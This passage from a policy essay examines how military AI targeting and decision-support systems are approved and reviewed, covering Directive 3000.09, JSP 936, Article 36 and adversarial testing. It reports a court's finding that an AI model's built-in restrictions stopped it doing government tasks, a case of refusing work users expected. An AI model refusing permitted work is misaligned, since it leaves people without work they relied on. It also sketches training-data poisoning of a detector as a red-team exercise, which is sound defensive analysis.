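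They rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. Explicit guidance gave a direct mandate, role, trigger or content requirement. Partial guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently. A rating of "absent" meant there was no meaningful guidance.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rights to it | Partial | No minimum content on where data came from, labelling quality or versions |
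| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific material is in supplementary guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data, model and settings |
| Management after fielding | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan or review gate |

The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. But Lugo and Davis found that the main software instruction has no fixed mechanism to verify, before execution begins, that people will be able to oversee the targeting system. They recommend a separate AI branch within the software route, with specified documents and reviews.

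The study analysed written rules, not how any real programme behaved. One person, the author with procurement experience, did all the rating. The researchers fixed their list of documents in November 2025, before the Hegseth memorandum and the later changes. Still, anyone can check the most relevant finding here, on human oversight, against the instruction. A programme to recommend targets can enter execution without a document showing that its operators will have the time and information to disagree.

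### Prototypes that go straight into use

Machine learning makes it harder to say when development starts, even on a procurement route with clear stages. Unlike a prototype fighter aircraft, a software prototype can enter operational use without anyone deciding that it should, because people need only a connection and accounts to use it. Each successful trial then gives them a reason to keep it. Maven grew in this way for years before it became a formally approved programme.

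The Navy has encouraged the same pattern. Courtney describes Task Force 59, which the Navy set up in 2021 to deploy commercial uncrewed boats with AI that detects unusual activity. The task force deliberately bypassed normal procurement so that developers would learn from users sooner. That is a sensible way to learn about a surveillance tool, but a required review at the start of a formal programme could then come years after the first operational use.

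A gate can depend on an event instead. For decision support, a suitable event is the first time a system's output about a real place or person reaches someone who can nominate or approve a target there. Before that, a team could run the prototype on live data and compare its output with analysts' results, as long as nobody acts on the prototype's output. The rule would apply whether officials called the work research, an experiment or a programme.

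### Models trained before a military buyer appears

A general language model may be finished before any armed force considers using it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by four federal agencies, including four by the Pentagon. In some cases, companies had offered AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. The sample was too small and selective to show how common this is. The report also cites a Stanford University estimate that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, so a company will often have chosen the data and trained the model before a military buyer is involved.

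The buyer must still decide whether to take the model, what to connect it to and on what terms. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about those terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the dispute in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), relying largely on facts that neither side contested. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

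In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that, based on Claude's training and testing, the company did not consider it safe for either use. Hegseth's January memorandum then required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and by 3 March Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk.

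Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It won an early ruling in California on 26 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the other designation while the case continued (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). The final rulings at this level were also split.

On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the law on supply chain risks. The judge noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority found that restrictions Anthropic had built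 into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

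The two courts described the technical risk differently. The California judge examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model. On the version for national security users, the ban on autonomous warfare was purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce it nor see directly how the military used the model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the court would probably agree, but it had not yet decided.

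Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to help choose targets. The two prohibited uses did not obviously include helping to choose targets, since officers approve the strikes that Maven proposes. The case shows how little a military can rely on its suppliers to set limits. A supplier may be unable to see whether the military keeps to its terms, and the military may switch to a supplier that sets none. There is a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how their forces use a lawful product. But a government that insists on this becomes responsible for finding out what the product cannot do, and should do so before connecting it to a targeting system.

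### Retraining that changes a fielded system

Engineers retrain a fielded model to add a new type of vehicle, correct a fault or keep up with an enemy's camouflage. Lugo and Davis warn that teams may treat such changes as ordinary software updates and skip the performance checks that a changed model needs. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models makes this problem more frequent, because the vendor may replace the whole model several times a year.

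Counting every small adjustment as new development would multiply approvals and lead engineers to put off useful repairs, but if no adjustment counted, a system could change completely after one approval. Regulators of medical software face the same choice with products they have already approved. A change to targeting software could require new approval if it introduces a new base model, source of data, class of target or region. Smaller changes could go ahead after the team reruns a fixed set of tests, including tests of functions that the change was not supposed to affect.

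### The case for acting early, and the Collingridge dilemma

Early choices can build in errors that are hard to remove later. If the instructions for labelling images have no category for ambulances, the detector will have to score each ambulance as some other vehicle, and adjusting a threshold later cannot correct this. Adding the category before labelling starts takes one line in the instructions, but adding it afterwards means going back through every labelled image. Lugo and Davis point out that retraining may become impossible in practice if a programme does not keep its labels and the documents that explain them.

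Money and time already spent also make projects harder to stop. GAO reports that the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle spent more than seven years in development before the decision to end it, and that the Navy's Constellation frigate spent more than five before it was cut from 20 ships to two. An Air Force official recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and over $7 billion. These cases are consistent with that effect but don't prove it, since officials may have had reasonable hopes of success for much of that time. Congress thought the problem serious enough to pass the Nunn-McCurdy law, which forces a review of major weapons whose costs grow too much. Targeting software is cheaper than a frigate, and probably becomes hard to stop more because people use it than because of what has been spent. Maven would be hard to withdraw from its users now, whatever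 a review found.

The British academic David Collingridge described the difficulty with this approach, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that change is slow and expensive. Soldiers discovered Maven's trouble with the weather only by using it, and a committee reading the proposal years earlier might not have thought to ask about weather. GAO has criticised traditional procurement because programmes that fix their requirements years in advance risk delivering systems that are already obsolete, and this criticism also counts against a heavy early review.

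Collingridge's dilemma is less severe for the next targeting system than it was for the first, because reviewers already know how such systems commonly fail, though not how often a particular one will fail. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep looking for signs that they were wrong. An early approval can follow this advice if it permits only the next piece of work.

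### Approval in four stages

One such arrangement would divide the decision among four approvals, each made when the relevant evidence becomes available.

| Approval | Main question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | What decision will the output inform, and which errors would be unacceptable? | The military need, earlier systems and simple estimates |
| Data | Do the data cover the places, targets and civilians the system will meet? | Samples, labels and records of origin |
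| Model | Does the trained model stay within the error limits? | Tests on data the developers have not seen |
| Use | Can this staff catch its mistakes in this operation? | Trials with users and current conditions |

The missile launcher detector described earlier scanned 100,000 vehicles and flagged 95 of the 100 launchers among them. If officials decide at the concept stage that at least half of all flagged vehicles must be real launchers, the detector can raise no more than 95 false alarms among the 99,900 other vehicles, a rate of about 0.095 per cent. The original detector's rate was 1 per cent, more than ten times that limit. Officials can work out the limit before any model exists, so they know more at the start than the dilemma suggests.

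Reviewers use the false-alarm limit to decide what data to ask for. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is within the limit, testers would need to try the detector on more than 3,000 randomly chosen vehicles that are not launchers, with no false alarms. A project with no plan to collect that many should fail the data approval. At the model approval, reviewers then compare the measured rate with the limit.

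A detector that passes may still be unsuitable for a particular operation. If the next area has 10 launchers among 100,000 vehicles, the same detector will find nine or ten of them and raise about 95 false alarms, so only about one in eleven of its flags will be right. Because results can change this much without any change to the software, approving the model cannot replace approving its use.

The arrangement works less well for commercial models. The supplier has already chosen the data and may refuse to disclose those choices, so the buyer has to rely on its own tests and should make them stricter. The concept approval still works, because officials can give it before anyone connects the model to targeting data. A prototype needs the use approval before its output reaches someone who can act on it. A major retraining needs a new model approval, and also a new data approval if the data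 are new.

The main objection is delay. Courtney reports that the services' ordinary process for authorising software on their networks routinely takes three to six months, far longer than the 30-day target for new models. Adding four more approvals would invite waivers. Officials could save time by preparing the tests and error limits in advance and applying them to each new model as it arrives. Some models will still miss the 30-day target, but that seems better than skipping the tests for software that informs lethal decisions.

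Each approver may also assume that another will catch the problem. In its 2022 strategy on responsible AI, which Courtney quotes, the Pentagon rejected the idea that a "simple 'ethical review' prior to acquisition" would be enough. Four simple reviews would not be enough either, because each approval needs its own grounds for refusal, such as the missing test vehicles in the example.

### Legal review under Article 36

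International law already requires one kind of early check. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This requirement is the basis of the legal weapons review.

The word "study" means the duty applies before any prototype exists. "Acquisition" and "adoption" cover a state that buys a finished product, so a military cannot avoid the review by buying a commercial model instead of training its own. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to begin reviewing a weapon at its conception and repeat the review as development proceeds. It also advises a new review when a state modifies an existing weapon in a way that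 changes its function, which could include some retraining.

Article 36 is weakly enforced. It does not require states to publish their reviews or show them to anyone, and only a minority of the parties are known to have a standing procedure. Britain is a party and conducts reviews. Israel and India have not joined the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the American military has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons that need senior approval to undergo a preliminary legal review before formal development and another legal review before fielding.

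It is disputed whether decision support falls under Article 36. The narrow reading excludes it because a program that produces a list cannot injure anyone, and states do not review maps or binoculars. The American rules support this reading, since they refer to weapons and weapon systems. The broader reading relies on the words "means or method". A method of warfare is a way of conducting hostilities, and a force that lets software nominate its targets has arguably changed how it conducts them. The software also affects whether commanders can meet their legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

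The broader reading is more convincing for software that directly informs a lethal decision. Unlike a map, a target-ranking program selects which buildings to bring to an officer's attention. But no settled state practice supports this reading, and a government can defend the narrow one. States that want the review can require it as policy without resolving the treaty question.

Even then, a legal review would cover only part of what should be checked at an early gate. Lawyers examine whether a system can be used lawfully in its normal or expected role. A detector with a high rate of false alarms may pass, because a careful staff could check every flag before acting. Whether the staff will have time to do so depends on the unit, its workload and the pace of the operation, and someone other than the lawyers has to assess this before the work goes ahead.

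## Senior sign-off

Lawyers can tell a military whether it may use a system, but they don't decide whether to build it. In the United States and Britain, very senior people make some of those decisions. The US Directive 3000.09 names the officials responsible but requires their approval only for certain weapons. Britain's JSP 936 covers almost all military AI but requires approval from the top of the ministry only for projects with a high risk rating.

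### Which weapons need American approval

Deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. A 2017 update changed only titles and references. In January 2023 the Pentagon issued the latest public version, which *Noteworthy* (Scharre, 2023) calls the first major update. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the rewrite, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. The approval procedure partly supports both Horowitz's and Klare's views. Its outline stayed the same, but the Pentagon added some checks and broadened the exceptions to them.

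The 2023 text requires senior approval for every autonomous weapon system outside four exempt groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only objects, not people
- operator-supervised weapons that engage objects to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
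- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against equipment

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and its wording is broad. A weapon that protects a crewed ship is exempt only when it intercepts sudden or massed attacks, but the directive sets no such limit for a weapon that protects a drone boat.

If a weapon is not exempt, the military service or agency responsible sends a request for approval to the under secretary of defense for policy. Three officials must all approve the weapon before formal development: that under secretary, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior American military officer. All three approvals are required again before fielding, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary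 for research and engineering.

Under the 2012 version, the same three officials approved a weapon at both points. The Pentagon later split one of their posts, which had covered both technology and buying, into two, so the official who accepts the test plan at the start no longer helps judge at the end whether the testing was good enough.

The first approval is required before formal development and the second before fielding. Large programmes enter formal development at Milestone B, and others enter it after the preliminary design review, when engineers present the basic design. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use by any procurement route, including a prototype project. A prototype that never entered formal development therefore still needs the second approval before troops use it in operations.

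### What the officials must verify

The U.S. Department of Defense lists seven things that the three officials must verify on each occasion. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the system, displays and training allow this |
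| Limits on an attack | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
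| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and trained operators can readily understand the displays |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Use will follow the principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

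The items on non-targets and AI ethics were new in 2023. Both would matter for software that informs lethal decisions, if the procedure covered such software.

The list before development consists almost entirely of designs and plans, which is unavoidable at that point. But none of the items requires a number, such as the highest rate of false alarms the officials would accept. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and the officials decide what is acceptable. "Appropriate" human judgment is just as open. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 American government paper that defends the word as flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. This flexibility is reasonable, since a missile interceptor and a loitering drone need different rules, but it also means that new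 officials could approve a design their predecessors refused, even if the policy stayed the same.

### The working group

The 2023 revision created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the officials. Breaking Defense describes the group as a central clearinghouse. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, its chief digital and AI officer, its director of operational testing and four offices of the Joint Staff. Its duties include helping senior leaders consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Breaking Defense also reports that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 with the addition of the group, a flow chart and the ethical principles.

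The group also advises the services, if they ask, on whether a weapon needs the review and what problems the review might raise. Early advice can improve a design while changes are still cheap, but the same people may help prepare a case and later brief the officials who judge it. The directive gives no member the task of arguing against approval. The two members with the most relevant knowledge, who represent the AI officer and the test director, have no vote because neither the AI officer nor the test director is an approving official.

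### Modified weapons

An approval covers later versions of a weapon unless their algorithms, missions, places of use, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. A version that differs this much needs both approvals again. An ordinary weapon that engineers convert into an autonomous one also needs both approvals, unless it falls into an exempt group.

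This is a good list for machine learning because it includes changes in the weapon's surroundings as well as in its code. Each new version is also compared with the one the officials approved, rather than last month's, so ten small rounds of retraining can add up to a substantial change. But somebody has to keep track of the total, and the directive does not define "substantially". The service that wants to use the new version makes the initial judgement and does not have to ask the working group.

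### Waivers for urgent military need

The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole procedure "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the four officials involved in the two approvals may request a waiver. The 2012 version joined its three officials with "and", so it could be read as requiring a joint request. Under the current wording, an official can make the request alone, even after a colleague has refused to approve the weapon.

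The 2012 directive also expressly barred the waiver from removing the requirement for a legal review, but the 2023 version dropped that exception. Under a waiver, senior officials therefore no longer have to confirm that the review took place. A waiver does not make an unreviewed weapon lawful, because another part of the directive still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The White House set tighter terms for a different exemption in its June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security. An agency may get an exception to keep buying from an AI company whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum, but the exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing within 30 days. The same terms could easily be applied to a weapon whose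 review has been waived.

### The public record of reviews

There is no public evidence that the procedure has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the directive began, the Congressional Research Service found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the senior review (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons.

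Congress has since passed three laws to find out more, which the Congressional Research Service summarises:

- The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and to explain it.
- The act for 2025 requires a yearly report to those committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
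- The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

The reports and notices go to Congress, and little of their content seems to have reached the public. The March 2026 summary mentions no approval, refusal or waiver. It adds that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

The silence could have several causes. The Pentagon may have approved weapons in secret, or perhaps no programme that needed approval has reached formal development. Programme managers may also have kept a human in the process so that their weapons would stay exempt. In that case, the directive would have succeeded only if the human chooses the targets rather than just accepting what the software proposes. A yearly count of requests, approvals, refusals, waivers and exemptions would help to distinguish these explanations while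 revealing very little to an enemy.

### The overdue revision

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. The update still does not appear to be public. The defence committees could hear of it before the public does, because the law requires a 30-day notice.

The memorandum gives little indication of what will happen to the senior approvals. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An article by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That is consistent with either leaving the decision to the three officials,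 who are part of the Pentagon, or passing it down to commanders.

Senator Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast to think through the consequences. Horowitz, now out of government, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. A Pentagon official told the outlet that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it allows autonomous weapons if the officials approve them.

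The revision will also have to cover the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for in September 2026 to speed up the use of drones and robots across the forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want the command to begin work by October 2027 and want to discuss buying powers for it with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, they wrote, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for approval, and treats the other combatant commands as users. A command that buys its own autonomous weapons would need the same duty to submit them, or there could be no organisation responsible for doing so.

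### The Senate's attempt to put the review into law

The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the existing review into law. Liang reports that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee's bill would require systems that operators can supervise and stop, fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. It would also ban the use of AI to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon and set up a store of incident reports. The committee is not hostile to autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

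A law would protect the review from the defence secretary, who can rewrite a directive, and from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board. But the review would also depend on staff. The Senate text would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

According to NOTUS, the bill had still not reached the Senate floor in the summer. Unless the final act includes the provision, the review will still be required only by Pentagon policy. Even if it does, a law that copied the existing procedure would have the same scope, so a program that ranks targets for a human would still not need senior sign-off.

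### Britain's five risk ratings

A target-ranking program needs approval in Britain. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a risk assessment at the start of every AI project and again after any change that could alter the risk. Each assessment produces one of five ratings, and the rating determines the level of approval required.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
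| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that oversee joint requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each year, the organisation's board must also send a statement to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, that its AI meets the ministry's ethical principles. The statement must be backed by evidence that auditors can check.

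This arrangement has two advantages over the American one. It covers decision support, and it keeps minor projects away from the most senior officials. Its weakness is that the rating measures residual risk, so it depends on safeguards that nobody can have tested before development.

### A target-ranking tool in the British system

Suppose the Army wants a tool that will nominate 2,000 targets a year, and that 1 per cent of them, or 20, will be civilian buildings. JSP 936 leaves the scoring method to separate guidance, so the scale here is invented. Any strike on a civilian building would be grave, and the rating depends on how many such strikes the ministry expects in a year: at least ten is critical, at least three is severe, at least one is major, and anything less is moderate.

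The team plans two safeguards. An analyst will check each nomination, and a military lawyer will then check what the analyst has passed.

| What the team assumes | Expected strikes on civilian buildings | Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 20 | Critical | Second permanent secretary or ministers |
| Analysts catch 95 per cent of errors, lawyers half of the rest | 0.5 | Moderate | The Army |
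| Analysts catch half, lawyers half of the rest | 5 | Severe | Second permanent secretary or ministers |
| Analysts catch half, lawyers none because they rely on the same file | 10 | Critical | Second permanent secretary or ministers |

The software is the same in every row. The team moves the decision from the second permanent secretary to the Army by assuming that analysts will catch 95 per cent of errors. It can do this honestly, because it is following the instruction in JSP 936 to assume that the safeguards work. The ministry also recommends that officials record and agree why a project should use AI instead of existing technology, but only for AI rated major or above, so the recommendation no longer applies once the rating falls to moderate.

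The special attention JSP 936 gives to AI used in applying force may not help. Such projects must go to the ministry's AI policy unit if their level of risk is high enough to warrant ownership at the top of the department, and the same table of ratings determines that level.

The ministry has a reasonable motive for using residual risk. Almost any system that informs a lethal decision would be rated critical without safeguards, and a rating that ignored them would give teams no reason to add any. A simple correction would be to count a safeguard only after a test has measured how well it works. The tool would then go to the second permanent secretary at the start, and the Army could take over later decisions once trials had shown that analysts catch the errors. Senior officials would see more projects, but at an early stage when the papers are short.

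### What a signatory can know before development

Before development starts, a senior official can settle the questions for a concept approval, and can find out how many people will check the system's output and whether there is money for realistic tests. These are mostly questions about the plan and the organisation, and a senior official may be better placed than an engineer to press for answers. The official cannot yet know how often the finished system will be wrong, how tired staff will treat its advice or how an enemy will try to fool it, so an approval that claims to settle these questions has little value.

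The approval should therefore state the assumption behind it and end if that assumption proves false. For the target-ranking tool, the official could approve a prototype on condition that analysts, working at wartime speed, catch at least 95 per cent of the errors in its lists. Testers can plant errors and count how many the analysts find. To be 95 per cent confident that the analysts meet that rate, testers would need to plant at least 59 errors and have the analysts find them all (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). The team could run this small trial with a mock-up before training any model.

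The American procedure does not provide for such conditions. Its flow chart has two outcomes: proceed, or do not develop or field the system. Officials may still attach conditions, but those who approve fielding are not required to check whether the programme met them.

### Several signatures or one

The three American officials bring different kinds of knowledge to a decision, and each can refuse to sign. But each may also assume that the others have looked harder. Suppose a proposal contains a serious flaw that one careful official would have a 50 per cent chance of noticing. If three equally careful officials work separately, the chance that at least one notices it is 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5^3). If each relies on the others and has only a 20 per cent chance of noticing it, the combined chance is about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8^3), slightly lower than for one careful official alone. The result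 is worse still if they all read the same briefing, because none of them will see a flaw that the briefing leaves out.

These figures are only illustrative, but the American procedure does make the problem more likely. All three officials must verify all seven items, so no one is individually responsible for any of them. A better procedure would keep the three vetoes and make one named person answerable for each item. For example, the research under secretary could answer for the test plan, and the vice chairman for whether a headquarters at war will have enough people to check the output.

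The sign-off should name a person, not only an office, since officials often leave before a system enters service. Under JSP 936, when AI passes from development to operational use, the senior officer for AI in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. A similar rule could apply whenever a signatory leaves, requiring the successor to accept the approval in writing or reopen it. Some officials will become too cautious if they know errors will be traced to them. That drawback is worth accepting for software that helps choose whom to kill, provided the record also protects officials who asked the right questions and received false answers.

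### Keeping approval from becoming routine

Few weapons seem to have gone through the American review, so its approvals have not become routine. They would if the review covered decision-support systems. Suppose a military has 200 such systems, and each needs approval again twice a year because of new models, data or regions. Officials with many other duties would then have to make 400 decisions a year, or about eight a week, and would soon sign whatever their staff put in front of them. Britain's graded approvals reduce the load, but only if the ratings are sound.

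Written reasons make it harder to sign without thinking. The American directive calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt from review but does not require the three officials who approve one to explain why, which gets the priorities backwards. JSP 936 goes further and requires senior leaders to keep proportionate evidence of their decisions about AI risk. A useful record would fit on a page. The signatory would name the most serious objection, explain why it was not decisive and say what finding would change the decision. If the same paragraph turns up in approvals for different systems, an auditor will know that the signatories are not considering each system separately.

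Teams may withdraw or repair weak proposals after early advice, so a low refusal rate would not prove that the officials are careless. The record should also count proposals that teams changed or withdrew before a decision.

Approvals should expire as well. Under Directive 3000.09, an approval lasts until somebody decides that the weapon has changed substantially, and the people best placed to notice such a change have reasons to overlook it. An expiry date would make the programme show that the approval is still justified. The White House wants the directive reviewed every year because AI changes so quickly, and a year would be a sensible limit for individual approvals too. Some approvals will expire during a war. The same officials could then extend an approval once, in writing, for 60 days. A commander would not lose a working system overnight, and the extension could not become permanent.

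## Mandatory adversarial review

An official who relies only on a programme's own documents will mostly learn of flaws that its team has noticed and is willing to disclose. Adversarial reviewers, who are independent of the programme, look for flaws the team missed or left out. The review is mandatory if the team cannot skip it, narrow its scope or choose the reviewers. An optional review would miss the cases that matter most, because teams with weak proposals have the most reason to decline it.

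Adversarial review differs from ordinary testing, legal review and ethics advice, though they can look similar. Suppose a team proposes a detector for mobile missile launchers. Ordinary testing measures the detector against its requirements, so if it must find 95 per cent of launchers, testers count how many it finds. An adversarial reviewer also questions the requirement, and might point out that it sets no limit on false alarms. A legal weapons review determines whether a military can use the detector lawfully, and the detector may pass even if a cheap decoy fools it every time. Ethics advisers help the team apply principles to its design. They work best as trusted colleagues, so they are badly placed to attack a design they helped shape.

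### Reviewing the plan, then the system

Before development, there is no system to test, so reviewers examine the case for building one. The table shows how they might challenge the case for the launcher detector.

| Part of the case | What the team might claim | How a reviewer might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Analysts miss launchers because they have too much imagery | Look up past misses and check whether the launchers were visible in any image |
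| Training data | The images cover the region | Count the images taken at night, in winter and in towns, and look for vehicles with no label of their own |
| Test plan | The detector will pass if it is 95 per cent accurate | Work out how many alarms will be false where launchers are rare |
| Human check | Analysts will reject false alarms | Give analysts a mock-up with planted errors, at wartime speed |
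| Enemy response | Camouflage will reduce accuracy slightly | Ask deception specialists to design a cheap decoy and estimate how many the enemy could build |
| Misuse | Only trained targeting staff will rely on the output | Trace who else could get an account, and what they might take a flag to mean |

Most of this needs only sample images, past reports, a mock-up and some interviews. The team is least likely to check the first row on its own, because it has already decided to build a detector. If the launchers that analysts missed were in tunnels, more training images would not help, and the money should go to other sensors.

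Reviewers can also plan an attack on the supply chain as an enemy would. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse AI-specific security risks, such as corrupted training data, as early as practicable. A reviewer would find out who collected and labelled the images, and work out how an enemy could add pictures that train the detector to ignore launchers with a certain mark.

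A badly chosen goal is also easier to correct at this stage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that developers reward for decisions that fit existing doctrine. Such a system may do badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics, which are by definition hard to anticipate in training data.

The reviewers must be free to conclude that the military should not build the system. JSP 936 accepts that gaps in assurance will make some applications too risky, and it forbids the use of AI in those cases. But its cover note says it is much more likely that teams can make a concept safe and ethical than that the concept is unacceptable in itself. A reviewer who shares that expectation will tend to look for ways to fix the system instead of reasons to reject it.

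Once a model exists, reviewers need a working copy that they can query as often as they like, with inputs they have altered. They can repaint vehicles, load a map that is two years old or feed false signals to one sensor, and see whether the staff notice. JSP 936 already requires teams to demonstrate that their AI works throughout its operating conditions, including at the edges, and behaves safely outside them. An adversarial review adds cases that the designers did not choose. The failures that reviewers predicted before development are a good place to start, because testing for them also shows whether the team acted on the earlier findings.

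### How many clean trials are enough

Test plans often rely on a run of cases without an error. Suppose officials will accept at most one serious error in 1,000 cases, and a test of 500 cases produces none. This is weak evidence that the system meets the limit, because a system with twice the permitted error rate would have about a 37 per cent chance of the same result (0.998^500).

If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When a test finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

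After 500 trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6 per cent, or six errors in 1,000 trials. Testers need about 3,000 error-free trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. If they allow for one error, they need about 4,700 trials, and if they allow for two, about 6,300.

Good systems can also fail this test. One with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. Its team will understandably want to try again, but repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing on any single attempt, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. Reviewers should therefore keep control of the test cases and record every attempt, including any the team calls a rehearsal.

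The bound also depends on the trials being independent. A drone video may contain 3,000 frames but show only 100 vehicles, each in 30 nearly identical frames. If the detector recognises a vehicle in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so the video counts as little more than 100 trials and the bound is about 3 per cent. The bound can also be much weaker for some conditions than it is overall. If only 60 of 3,000 separate trials took place at night, a result with no failures supports a bound of 0.1 per cent overall but only about 5 per cent at night. A reviewer who reads the test plan before development can ask for more night trials while there is still time to arrange them.

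### Why most alarms can be wrong

A large trial can still mislead if it has the wrong mix of objects. A classifier's accuracy has two parts: sensitivity, the share of real targets that it flags, and specificity, the share of other objects that it leaves unflagged. Suppose both are 95 per cent, and 1 object in 100 is a military target.

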